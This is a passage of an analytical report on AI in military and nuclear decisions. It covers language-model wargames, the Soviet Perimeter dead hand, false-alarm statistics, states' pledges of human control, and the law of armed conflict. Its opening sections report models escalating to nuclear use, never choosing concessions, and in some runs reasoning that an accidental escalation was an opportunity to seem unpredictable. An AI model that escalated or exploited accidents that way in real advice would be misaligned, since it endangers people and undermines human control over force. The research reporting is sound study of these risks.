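Payne's games provide the most direct evidence on retaliation. After 268 nuclear moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The figure fell to 18% when the move involved using a tactical nuclear weapon or went further. These moves usually led to counter-escalation. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to surrender. But both players moved at the same time, so a model's next action was not purely a reply to its opponent's last one.

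The games also included accidents, which makes them relevant to the false-alarm argument. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more escalatory one. It reported the change to that model but showed the opponent only the action. About 86% of the games had at least one accident. In some cases, the model's written reasoning described its own accident as an opportunity, because it might make the model seem unpredictable to its opponent.

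Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and Claude never did. The rule could only make actions more violent, which biased the results toward escalation, but they still show how little room for error a player has near the top of the scale.

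Models chose nuclear weapons far less often in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues. The models responded to 76 crisis scenarios by recommending no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and either threatening or using them in between 8% and 23%, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results. It recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64% of its appearances in Payne's games, and launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs. One reason is that a game gives the model many turns in which it can use nuclear weapons, while a scenario gives it only one. The stakes, options and instructions also differed. Because of these differences,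 a single figure for how likely a model is to use nuclear weapons means very little.

### What changes the answers

Elbaum and Panter reduced escalation with two simple measures. First, they lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Cutting it from 1 to 0.01 lowered the average escalation score by 48%. Second, they told the model to write out its strategy before acting. When the instruction asked for ways to de-escalate, the score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions fell to none from an average of 0.08 per country in each simulation, or about six in total across eight countries and ten simulations.

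Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that some escalation comes from careless use, but they tested only one small model, and it still escalated to some extent under every treatment. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A commander under pressure to win might remove the instruction, and neither side can control how the other sets up its model.

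Changing the scenario or the country also had large effects. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. The deadline marked the end of the game and did not limit the model's time to think. The scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways. Jensen and colleagues found that changing the country a model advised had a greater effect than adding sentences about an existential threat and a possible nuclear strike. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. The researchers note that some of this difference might reflect the countries' real policies.

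In Touchent's simpler scenario, only one country has nuclear weapons, and launching them guarantees victory. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English prompt, instructing the model to reason in English raised the rate to 93%, while instructing it to reason in Japanese brought the rate to 37%. Five other models recommended launching in most runs, whatever the language. These results don't measure retaliation, because the opponent had not used nuclear weapons and could not fire back.

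A model can give different advice when it is asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with two minutes to decide would probably see only one answer and would not know that another run might have advised the opposite.

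### How much the simulations can prove

The most obvious objection is that the models are playing a role in a game. Payne had them play leaders with set personalities, one of whom was described as unpredictable. Touchent presented the decision as a board-game move because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. Those refusals matter because refusing to advise on a real strike is very different behavior from launching one in a game.

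An AI's goals may also cause escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They ran each version only a few times, so the finding is promising but preliminary. They propose a few hundred runs with one model, varying the goals and the menu separately.

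Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models fail to de-escalate because of their training data. Models learn from published works on nuclear strategy, which cover threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. States also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They argue that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about human crises. This is right, but it is less reassuring if officers come to rely on models for advice.

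Newer models have also overtaken all those tested in the five experiments, and they may behave differently. Running an old model more often would not help. League and Dawson point out that repeated runs give a more precise measurement of a model's bias but do not remove it.

Few studies compare language models with people in a simulated crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The scenario is unusually relevant because it includes a misfire by a weapon set to fire automatically. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. The game offered no nuclear options.

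The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) found the reverse in another exercise, in which an AI and a human team each played America's National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The AI tried to minimise confrontation. The human team decided not to defend two outlying islands by force, but it sent ships to run the Chinese blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. These two comparisons do not establish whether people or models are more likely to escalate, and none of the five experiments in the table put human players through the same decisions.

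### The case for automatic replies

Automatic retaliation might also prevent attacks. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, deterrence requires a threat that the enemy understands and believes, and some assurance that the enemy will be left alone if it complies. Automatic retaliation can make the threat easier to believe because the attacker cannot hope that a frightened leader will back down. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason.

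Software could also be more restrained than people, because it has no anger or fear of looking weak, and engineers can limit it to one small reply. In the toy model, two systems set to 0.8 would de-escalate an exchange that two angry commanders might expand. If both sides knew the settings, neither would have to guess the other's next move.

This argument has two problems. First, a threat can only deter somebody who is deciding whether to attack. In a false alarm nobody has made that decision, so a more credible threat doesn't prevent the mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that automatic fire cuts the yearly chance of a real attack from 2% to 1%. That benefit disappears if the system also has a 1% chance each year of starting an equally harmful exchange by mistake.

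Second, restraint can encourage aggression. In the National Security Institute's exercise, the AI's tendency to avoid confrontation made the team playing China more willing to move aggressively, although its members were Americans imagining how China would act. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained and lost every game against the other models. A state that sets its replies to 0.8 may therefore need another way to deter repeated attacks, such as the possibility that leaders will order a larger response.

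A restrained system also has to recognise when the other side is trying to stop. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If B deliberately fires one shell into an empty field to save face, a person may see a chance to end the exchange, while A's battery detects another attack and fires back. A limit on the number of automatic replies would help because it does not depend on the software interpreting B's intent correctly.

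A state may be able to get some of the benefit of automated retaliation by automating only interception and leaving the decision to strike back to people. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. When Japan and the United States set their missile defences to fully autonomous, they showed that they were ready to fight, but the defences would have fired only at incoming weapons. China responded by watching. This evidence is weak because it comes from one move in one game.

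## Can nuclear retaliation be left to machines?

No missile defence could reliably stop a large nuclear attack, so nuclear states depend on the threat to strike back. A first strike that killed their leaders, or cut the links between leaders and missiles, might remove that threat. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to preserve its ability to retaliate after such a strike. Perimeter came closer to automated nuclear retaliation than any other known system.

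### What Perimeter was built to do

Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as the Dead Hand, sends the launch order when the normal channels have failed. According to missilery.info, a reference site on Soviet missiles, a government decree of 30 August 1974 ordered Perimeter's main component, a rocket that carries a powerful radio transmitter. The rocket would broadcast the launch order and the authorising codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenals. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

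The chapter lists three conditions for launching without an order from the supreme commander, the country's leader. Equipment at a command centre had to confirm that the centre had lost contact with him. Detectors, which apparently measured seismic signals and other effects, had to record nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The leader also had to have given permission in advance, probably early in the crisis. Officers at the centre could then launch with their own codes.

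Western intelligence apparently missed the significance of an early test. On 13 November 1984, the Soviets fired two long-range missiles 40 minutes apart. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) recounts that American intelligence tracked both and saw what looked like an ordinary exercise. The gap would be consistent with the first missile being a command rocket that was still transmitting when the second took off.

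Accounts differ on whether the final version needed a person to decide to launch. Blair wrote that it enabled thousands of warheads to launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. The book chapter says that this was only the original plan. Under that plan, a leader who received the first signs of an attack could have started a timer, and the command rockets would have launched by themselves unless somebody stopped them. The planners rejected this version because they might have been unable to stop it, and "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed it. Hoffman, in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, says that Soviet leaders instead built a semi-automatic system, which left the decision to three duty officers in a deep underground bunker.

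A 2012 West Hawaii Today profile of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer, also mentions duty officers and says he visited their bunkers in the early 1980s. But Smith's *The Dead Hand* (2009) cites declassified interviews in which some former Soviet officials doubted that the system was ever fully deployed, while other testimony suggested that it might have been fully automatic. These are probably the interviews that a Pentagon contractor compiled in 1995 and that appear in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

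The semi-automatic version is the most likely, although the evidence for it is thin. The book chapter acknowledges that there is "almost no information" about Russia's command system and draws mainly on Blair and Yarynich, so accounts that agree may come from the same few people. The duty officers might also have been a weak check, because they would have had little information beyond the equipment's signals that Moscow was silent and that detectors had recorded explosions.

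In peacetime the Soviets also used machines to restrain their leaders. The leader could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order staff to generate the signal by hand, which made it harder for one man to start a nuclear war.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at American command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches. Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, a study of American nuclear command, that the alarm led to a threat assessment conference, a call in which commanders evaluate a warning, but not to the next stage, a missile attack conference.

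A faulty computer chip caused two more alarms, on 3 and 6 June 1980. Communications equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of incoming missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. The figures on the screens kept changing, different command posts saw different numbers, and the sensors again showed no attack.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to recognise as false because the sensor itself was wrong. Satellites reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, thought five missiles were too few for a real first strike. He reported a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of missile engines.

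Petrov, whom people often credit with preventing a nuclear war, made a good decision under great pressure, but he was not the last safeguard. According to the book chapter, the system could not send the "missile attack" signal on satellite data alone, because radars had to confirm the launches. The chapter adds that a large enough number of satellite detections might go to the top leaders automatically, without staff confirming them. The leaders could then have had to assess a false warning before the radars could detect anything.

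Even a sensor that works correctly can cause a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected an unidentified rocket that turned out to be carrying scientific instruments from Norway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the alarm activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, and for a few minutes the Russians mistook the rocket for a missile launched by an American submarine.

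People recognised all of these mistakes, but that is weak evidence of human reliability, because one failure could have led to a war that left few people to study it. Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, points out that time is so short that the procedures for assessing a warning are almost automatic, even with people in charge. There may be little or no time to correct a false alarm.

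### The case for a dead hand

The case for automation starts with the same shortage of time. According to Hays, an intercontinental attack would give 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and an attack by submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles possibly only a few minutes. In that time, commanders have to assess the warning and reach the president, who has to choose a response and authenticate the order.

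In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based American dead hand that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. An enemy would then gain nothing by killing the president first.

Automation might also make a nuclear threat more credible, since a machine can't back down for fear of the enemy's reply. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this argument on more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that people controlled the Russian weapons, and others read that a computer would launch them automatically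 if sensors detected NATO intervening.

Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. The politicians didn't, on average, find the automated threat more believable, but they were nine points more likely to support backing down. The result for the politicians is weak because, if about 50 of them read each version and gave a yes-or-no answer, a nine-point gap could easily be due to chance. The scenario also involves a threat to use nuclear weapons first, so the findings are better evidence for the general idea that automation adds credibility than for automated retaliation.

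A threat also has to be public to deter anyone. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" that the Soviet Union had kept Perimeter secret. But an enemy may not believe an announcement, because a state could get the same benefit by pretending to have such a system. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a state would be very unlikely to prove its claim by showing the enemy its source code. They think automation can make a threat more effective, but that the risk of malfunction, hacking and misplaced trust is too great for NATO countries to adopt it.

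Lowther and McGiffin's concern about surviving a first strike is more serious, but there are other ways to address it. Britain's prime minister writes "letters of last resort" that tell submarine captains what to do if all communications are lost. Like a dead hand, the letters record a decision in advance, but a person carries it out and can take time to find out what happened. This works because a submarine at sea is hard to destroy. A state whose missiles are mostly in silos has more reason to fear a first strike.

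The trigger for a dead hand matters as much as whether it is automatic. Perimeter would have waited for nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A leader who trusted it might have felt less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. But a machine that must fire before enemy missiles land has to rely on warning sensors, so a false alarm could set it off.

### How much an alarm proves

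Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a nuclear attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor detects every attack but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days on average. Over 100,000 days, we would expect one real attack and about 100 false alarms, so an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real.

If a is the daily chance of an attack and f the daily chance of a false alarm, and both are small, then

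P(attack | alarm) ≈ a / (a + f)

A second sensor of the same quality helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's. If each sensor gave a false alarm once in 1,000 days, both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. But if a tenth of false alarms had a cause that affects both sensors, joint false alarms would occur about once in 10,000 days, and most of the benefit would be lost.

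| Alarm required from | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 2.7 years | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 2,700 years | 91% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 27 years | 9% |

In the last case, a machine that launched on every joint alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 27 years. Even in the best case, about one in 11 of its launches would be a mistake.

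If the daily chance of an attack rose to 1 in 1,000 during a crisis, a joint alarm from the partly linked sensors would be right 91% of the time. But crises also bring military exercises, missile movements and cyberattacks. If these made shared false alarms ten times as common, the figure would fall to 50%. A program with a fixed estimate of the risk of attack would be wrong either in calm periods or in crises, and nobody has enough data on nuclear attacks to set the estimate accurately.

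Requiring two alarms also makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor independently missed 10% of attacks, the pair would fail to give a joint alarm in 19% of them. The Soviet system allowed a warning based on radar alone because its satellites could not see every launch site, but it probably applied stricter criteria in that case.

### When one model reads both sensors

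The United States requires evidence from two independent kinds of sensor, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles in flight. According to Hays, the American military is exploring the use of AI to combine data from different sensors and distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight.

If a single model interprets both streams of data, the alarms may not be independent even if the sensors are. The model may have learned from the same simulated attacks for both streams, or an enemy may have tampered with its training data. The 1979 false alarm was a simple version of this problem, and officers found the mistake because they could still check the sensors separately.

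A more accurate model may not solve the problem. Suppose it cuts each sensor's false alarms from one in 1,000 days to one in 10,000, but half of those that remain affect both sensors. A joint alarm then has about a 17% chance of being real. That is higher than the 9% in the table but far below the 91% for two less accurate sensors with independent errors.

To match that 91%, the combined system would have to produce no more than one false alarm in a million days. Engineers would need about three million days (more than 8,000 years) without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it met this standard. Simulations can provide more test cases, but only for causes of error that somebody has thought to include, and few engineers would have thought to include the sunlight that caused the satellites' false alarm in 1983.

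AI could still help. Hays argues that clearer warning data could give leaders more time to confer, and a program that spots a failing sensor could prevent false alarms. The calculation supports separate models for the satellites and the radars, trained on different data, and letting officers see readings from each sensor that neither model has processed. Hays also wants independent audits and puts resilience ahead of speed, because faster processing could bypass the sensors needed to confirm a first warning.

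### What the nuclear powers have promised

The nuclear powers' pledges of human control differ in what they cover. The table summarises the main ones listed by the Arms Control Association, which lists none for Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
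| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgment has a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| China | Xi's statement with Biden, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Britain | AI strategy, June 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022, noted in its 2026 report | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on use |
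| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the UN | Supports human control and urges all nuclear states to endorse it |

The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi matters most politically because it commits two rivals to the same principle, but it is brief and not legally binding. The American, British and French wording goes further, because "informing" a decision could include the warning and advice that a leader receives. None of these states has explained what a person must do at that stage, so an officer who forwards a model's assessment without checking it might satisfy the wording.

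The US Congress has written part of the principle into law. Under its defence act for 2025, AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Hays notes that the provision also covers the integrity of nuclear safeguards and the validation of messages from command authorities. The provision is a statement of policy and sets no technical test.

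Other efforts have produced weaker results. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI included a promise of human control over nuclear weapons, but the published version dropped it. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that urges nuclear states to publish policies keeping AI-enabled command systems under human control. It asks them to affirm that such systems will not on their own start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

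### What the pledges leave open

A state can pledge that a person will decide whether to launch, but AI may still influence what that person believes. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may not know that AI has influenced the intelligence they receive. He found no evidence in September 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". An error in a conventional surveillance program could then be repeated by several agencies and reach the president in a briefing.

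American nuclear forces already use AI. Their commander told Congress in March 2026 that it was "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission, including the analysis of large streams of data. This does not mean AI has a role in launch decisions. Hays found no explicit American policy decision to put AI into the most critical parts of the nuclear command system.

Software could also influence which options a leader sees. American planners prepare nuclear strikes in advance and can adapt them during a crisis. Kimball warns that a president with little time could receive a list of responses devised by algorithms. The president would still choose, as every pledge requires, but might never see an option to wait or to respond without nuclear weapons. Language models gave unstable advice in simulated crises, which is a good reason not to use them to prepare such lists.

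None of the pledges clearly covers conventional attacks that could provoke a nuclear response. AI may make it easier to find mobile launchers and submarines, which a state expects to survive a first strike. A state that fears losing them has more reason to fire early. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he doesn't name the target or explain what part AI played. India's air force denied at the time that it had hit Kirana Hills, where some reports placed Pakistani nuclear weapons.

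Warning systems are dangerous targets too. According to the book chapter, Russian doctrine allows for a nuclear first strike after an attack on key parts of the early-warning or command system. Targeting software that classifies an early-warning radar only as a large military radar could therefore rank it highly without accounting for the nuclear risk. Satellites create a similar problem. Hays writes that a group of American satellites certified for nuclear orders mainly carries conventional communications, so an enemy trying to disrupt a conventional operation by interfering with them could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

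### Firebreaks and the end of launch on warning

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome. Kimball, who spoke at a meeting of Nobel laureates nearby that month, says it urged governments to work with AI developers and others to avoid recklessly integrating AI into nuclear operations. Kimball's own proposals centre on "firebreaks", barriers in a command system that stop an automated action from leading to nuclear use without human approval.

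The clearest safeguard is to physically separate AI warning software from the systems that can launch weapons. This would prevent a software error from directly firing a missile, and a state that already requires a human order would give up little by adopting it. A false warning could still persuade the person who gives that order. Kimball would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, including during a war. This would address the problem of the algorithmic menu, but officials would have to decide whether the ban covers intelligence software that only locates possible targets.

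Other states could not easily check any of this. Schwartz and Horowitz favour a treaty against automated launch, but acknowledge that verifying compliance would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible. They argue that a formal commitment would still give states more to lose by cheating. Kimball proposes independent audits and regular reports to an international group of experts. These could expose careless practice in a state that cooperates, but are unlikely to reveal software that a state wants to hide.

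Ending launch on warning would deal with false alarms more directly. A state that waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating would gain another source of evidence. In the example of two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms, suppose a separate network of explosion detectors also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the sensors' errors, an alarm from all three would have a 99% chance of being real. Leaders could also take longer to decide, since the missiles they feared losing would already have survived or been destroyed.

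The objection to waiting is that a state could lose its land-based missiles, its leaders and many of its communications. This objection is strong for a state that relies on silos, and waiting could even make a dead hand more attractive to it. It is weaker for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate after a first strike if orders still reached them. American policy is deliberately ambiguous. Hays says that American plans include elements of launching on warning, launching after the first explosions and waiting until the attack is over.

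A state can give up its policy of launching on warning without a treaty, but it needs forces and communications that can survive an attack. Spending on these would also weaken the case for an automated response. Giving up this policy would protect the state from its own false alarms even if its rivals kept their missiles ready to launch.

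## What does the law require before a strike or a retaliation, and who answers for errors?

International law has two sets of rules on armed force, neither of which makes an exception for software. The first governs whether a state may use force against another state at all, and the second governs whom and what its forces may attack once fighting has begun. A battery that returns fire in an existing war mainly has to satisfy the second set, but one that returns fire across a peaceful border, like those in the false-alarm example, has to satisfy both.

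### When a score leaves doubt

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the targeting rules most fully. Most states have joined it, including Russia, Ukraine, China and Britain. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The treaty therefore does not bind Israel in Gaza or either side in the war between the United States and Iran. Customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, still requires all of these states to observe distinction, proportionality and precautions, but they disagree about some of the details.

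One of those details is how to treat a person or object whose status is in doubt. Articles 48 and 51 forbid attacks on civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, and under Article 50(1) a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) applies the same presumption to houses, schools and other objects that normally have a civilian use. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if "substantial" doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The American law of war manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. Since a revision in July 2023, it has instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

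Suppose a scoring program puts a man on a list, and 95% of the names on that list are fighters. If the officer reviewing the list knows nothing else about the man, there is a 5% chance that he is a civilian. Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so a high score does not excuse skipping a check that the officer has time to make, and an officer reviewing a list often has time. Soldiers under fire often shoot on weaker evidence, but they usually cannot check further. Few officers would know the 95% figure anyway, because turning a score into a probability requires an estimate of how many fighters the army has not yet found.

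A score may also measure a person's affiliation with an armed group rather than whether the law allows that person to be attacked. The Red Cross's 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities treats members of an armed group as targets only if they have a continuing combat role, so a clerk on the group's payroll remains a civilian. The United States takes a broader view of membership. A program trained to recognise affiliation might rate the clerk as highly as a gunman, and its output cannot settle which legal view is correct. *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict* (Deeks, 2020) proposes building the law into such tools, but its method still has people interpret the program's predictions in light of that law.

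In a review published in May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the US Joint Staff had also not standardised how confident commanders must be in the intelligence to positively identify a target. The Joint Staff replied that its task had been only to standardise the vocabulary. Two commands could therefore look at the same score and file and disagree on whether the target had been positively identified.

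### Weighing harm, and the time to check

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) contain the proportionality rule. Software can estimate how many civilians a bomb will kill, but somebody still has to judge the military advantage of hitting the target. That judgment should allow for mistakes. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a man marked as a target is a fighter and an independent 80% chance that he is at home. The strike then has a 72% chance of killing a fighter, while ten civilians are in the house either way. A commander who weighs their deaths against the certain death of a fighter overstates the expected advantage by almost 40%, and a fixed limit on civilian deaths does not correct this error.

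An essay in Tech Policy Press objects that the law judges each strike separately, so a thousand strikes in a day might each be lawful and together kill thousands of civilians. Its author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. This is a real weakness, although the law is not quite so narrow. Several NATO states say they measure military advantage from an attack as a whole, and a state that adds up the advantage of many strikes should add up the harm too. Article 57(3) also requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers civilians least. A program that ranks targets only by speed could lead a force to break that rule hundreds of times without anybody deciding to.

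Most disputes about rushed reviews are about what counts as "feasible", which Britain defines as "practicable or practically possible, taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time". If a launcher is about to fire, a two-minute check may be all that is feasible. This is much harder to argue for a force that produces a thousand targets a day and assigns five people to review them, because the force created the shortage of time. Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out, so the planners' choice of pace and staffing is open to legal criticism. Any military value in speed would justify rushed reviews only for targets that might move.

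Software can also raise the standard, because a check that takes seconds is feasible in cases where one that takes an analyst a day is not. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes that American forces usually review the file on a planned target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer vision to compare old and new satellite images. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this before the strike on the school in Minab. If the comparison is quick and the tool is available, a force will struggle to argue that running it on every fixed target is infeasible.

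### Does targeting software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a legal review of every new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. No treaty requires the United States to conduct these reviews, but it has done so as a matter of policy since 1974.

A munition that seeks out radars clearly needs a legal review, but lawyers disagree about decision-support software. Those who would exempt it say that it releases no weapon and that the bombs have already been reviewed. They add that if every program that informs an attack needed a review, a force would have to review its maps and spreadsheets. Others argue that the software can count as a "method" of warfare, because a program that proposes thousands of homes to bomb can change how an army fights far more than a new fuse does. This seems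 the better reading when staff treat the program's output much like an order. A reasonable line would be to review software that nominates, scores or ranks people and objects for attack, and to exempt programs that only display information.

Somebody has to keep monitoring a program in use, even if it was reviewed before purchase, because its accuracy can change. In the earlier example of two thresholds, changing a single setting cut the share of correct names from 65% to 39%, and retraining a program on new data can change that share just as much. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review that drew on a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,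 report shows* (2026), officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, but the Pentagon's guidance on monitoring comes from a memo that project teams are not bound to follow.

### Can a state decide in advance to strike back?

The UN Charter bans force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary law also requires force used in self-defence to be necessary, meaning that no peaceful option would do, and proportionate, meaning limited to what defeating the attack requires. This proportionality test is different from the one for individual strikes. A state that destroyed an empty barracks in response to a single shell, after the attack was over, could fail the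 self-defence test without harming any civilians.

Many states and scholars also accept self-defence against an attack that has not yet landed but leaves "no moment for deliberation", as the American secretary of state Daniel Webster put it in 1842. States may never lawfully use force for revenge.

The victim must also establish who attacked it. The United States struck Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and justified the strikes as a response to a missile and a mine that had damaged ships. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the International Court of Justice put the burden of proof on the United States and found that it had not shown Iran to be responsible for either the missile or the mine. The court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". An automated system would have only seconds to assess the kind of evidence that staff had days to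 assess in this case.

Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, ask what a program would need to do to make these judgements. An automatic defence against cyberattacks would have to classify the operation as an armed attack, a lesser use of force or some other unlawful interference, then choose a type of response that the law permits in that case and keep it necessary and proportionate. They think machine learning is well suited to detecting a cyberattack in progress, because the traffic forms patterns that engineers can measure. They think it is much less suited to predicting an armed attack, because few have occurred since 1945, those few differ greatly, and a state that masses troops may be bluffing.

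The law is also hard to turn into code. States disagree about what counts as an armed attack, and one state's view may change with its government, so programmers would have to pick an interpretation and keep revising it. The table separates what a government could settle beforehand from what depends on the event, building on the analysis by Deeks and colleagues.

| Legal question | What rules can fix in advance | What remains open |
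|---|---|---|
| Has an armed attack occurred? | The scale and type of harm that count | Whether the alarm is real |
| Who is responsible? | Which kinds of evidence to require | Whether the apparent attacker is the true one |
| Is force necessary? | No reply once the attack has stopped | Whether a warning or a blocked connection would be enough |
| Is the reply proportionate? | A ceiling on its size | The overall harm to the other state, weighed against the defensive aim |

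Size and timing are therefore the easiest parts to automate, and attribution is the hardest. Deeks and colleagues give the example of malicious code that blows up power stations in one state while running on servers in another. The second state denies having written the code and refuses to switch the servers off. Deeks and colleagues leave open whether the first state may bomb the servers without knowing who is behind the attack.

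Deeks and colleagues advise limiting an automatic cyber response to the smallest effect that will halt the attack until a person can assess it, and alerting that person at once. Any further response should wait for a decision by political and military leaders. They accept that people may be unable to predict each step a learning system will take, provided that its limits keep every possible step lawful. This standard is sensible for blocking network traffic, where the limits can be tight, but difficult to meet for a missile fired at a launcher, because limiting the size of the strike does not ensure that the system has identified the launch point correctly. A state must also immediately report its actions in self-defence to the Security Council, and Deeks and colleagues doubt that anyone would accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as an explanation.

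In the border example, A fires first in response to an attack that never happened, so it cannot point to the armed attack that Article 51 requires. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake could excuse A. B has suffered a real attack, but the International Court of Justice has said that a mere frontier incident may not be grave enough to count as an armed attack. The United States rejects that threshold and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force. Two automated systems programmed with these different views could each classify its own fire as lawful.

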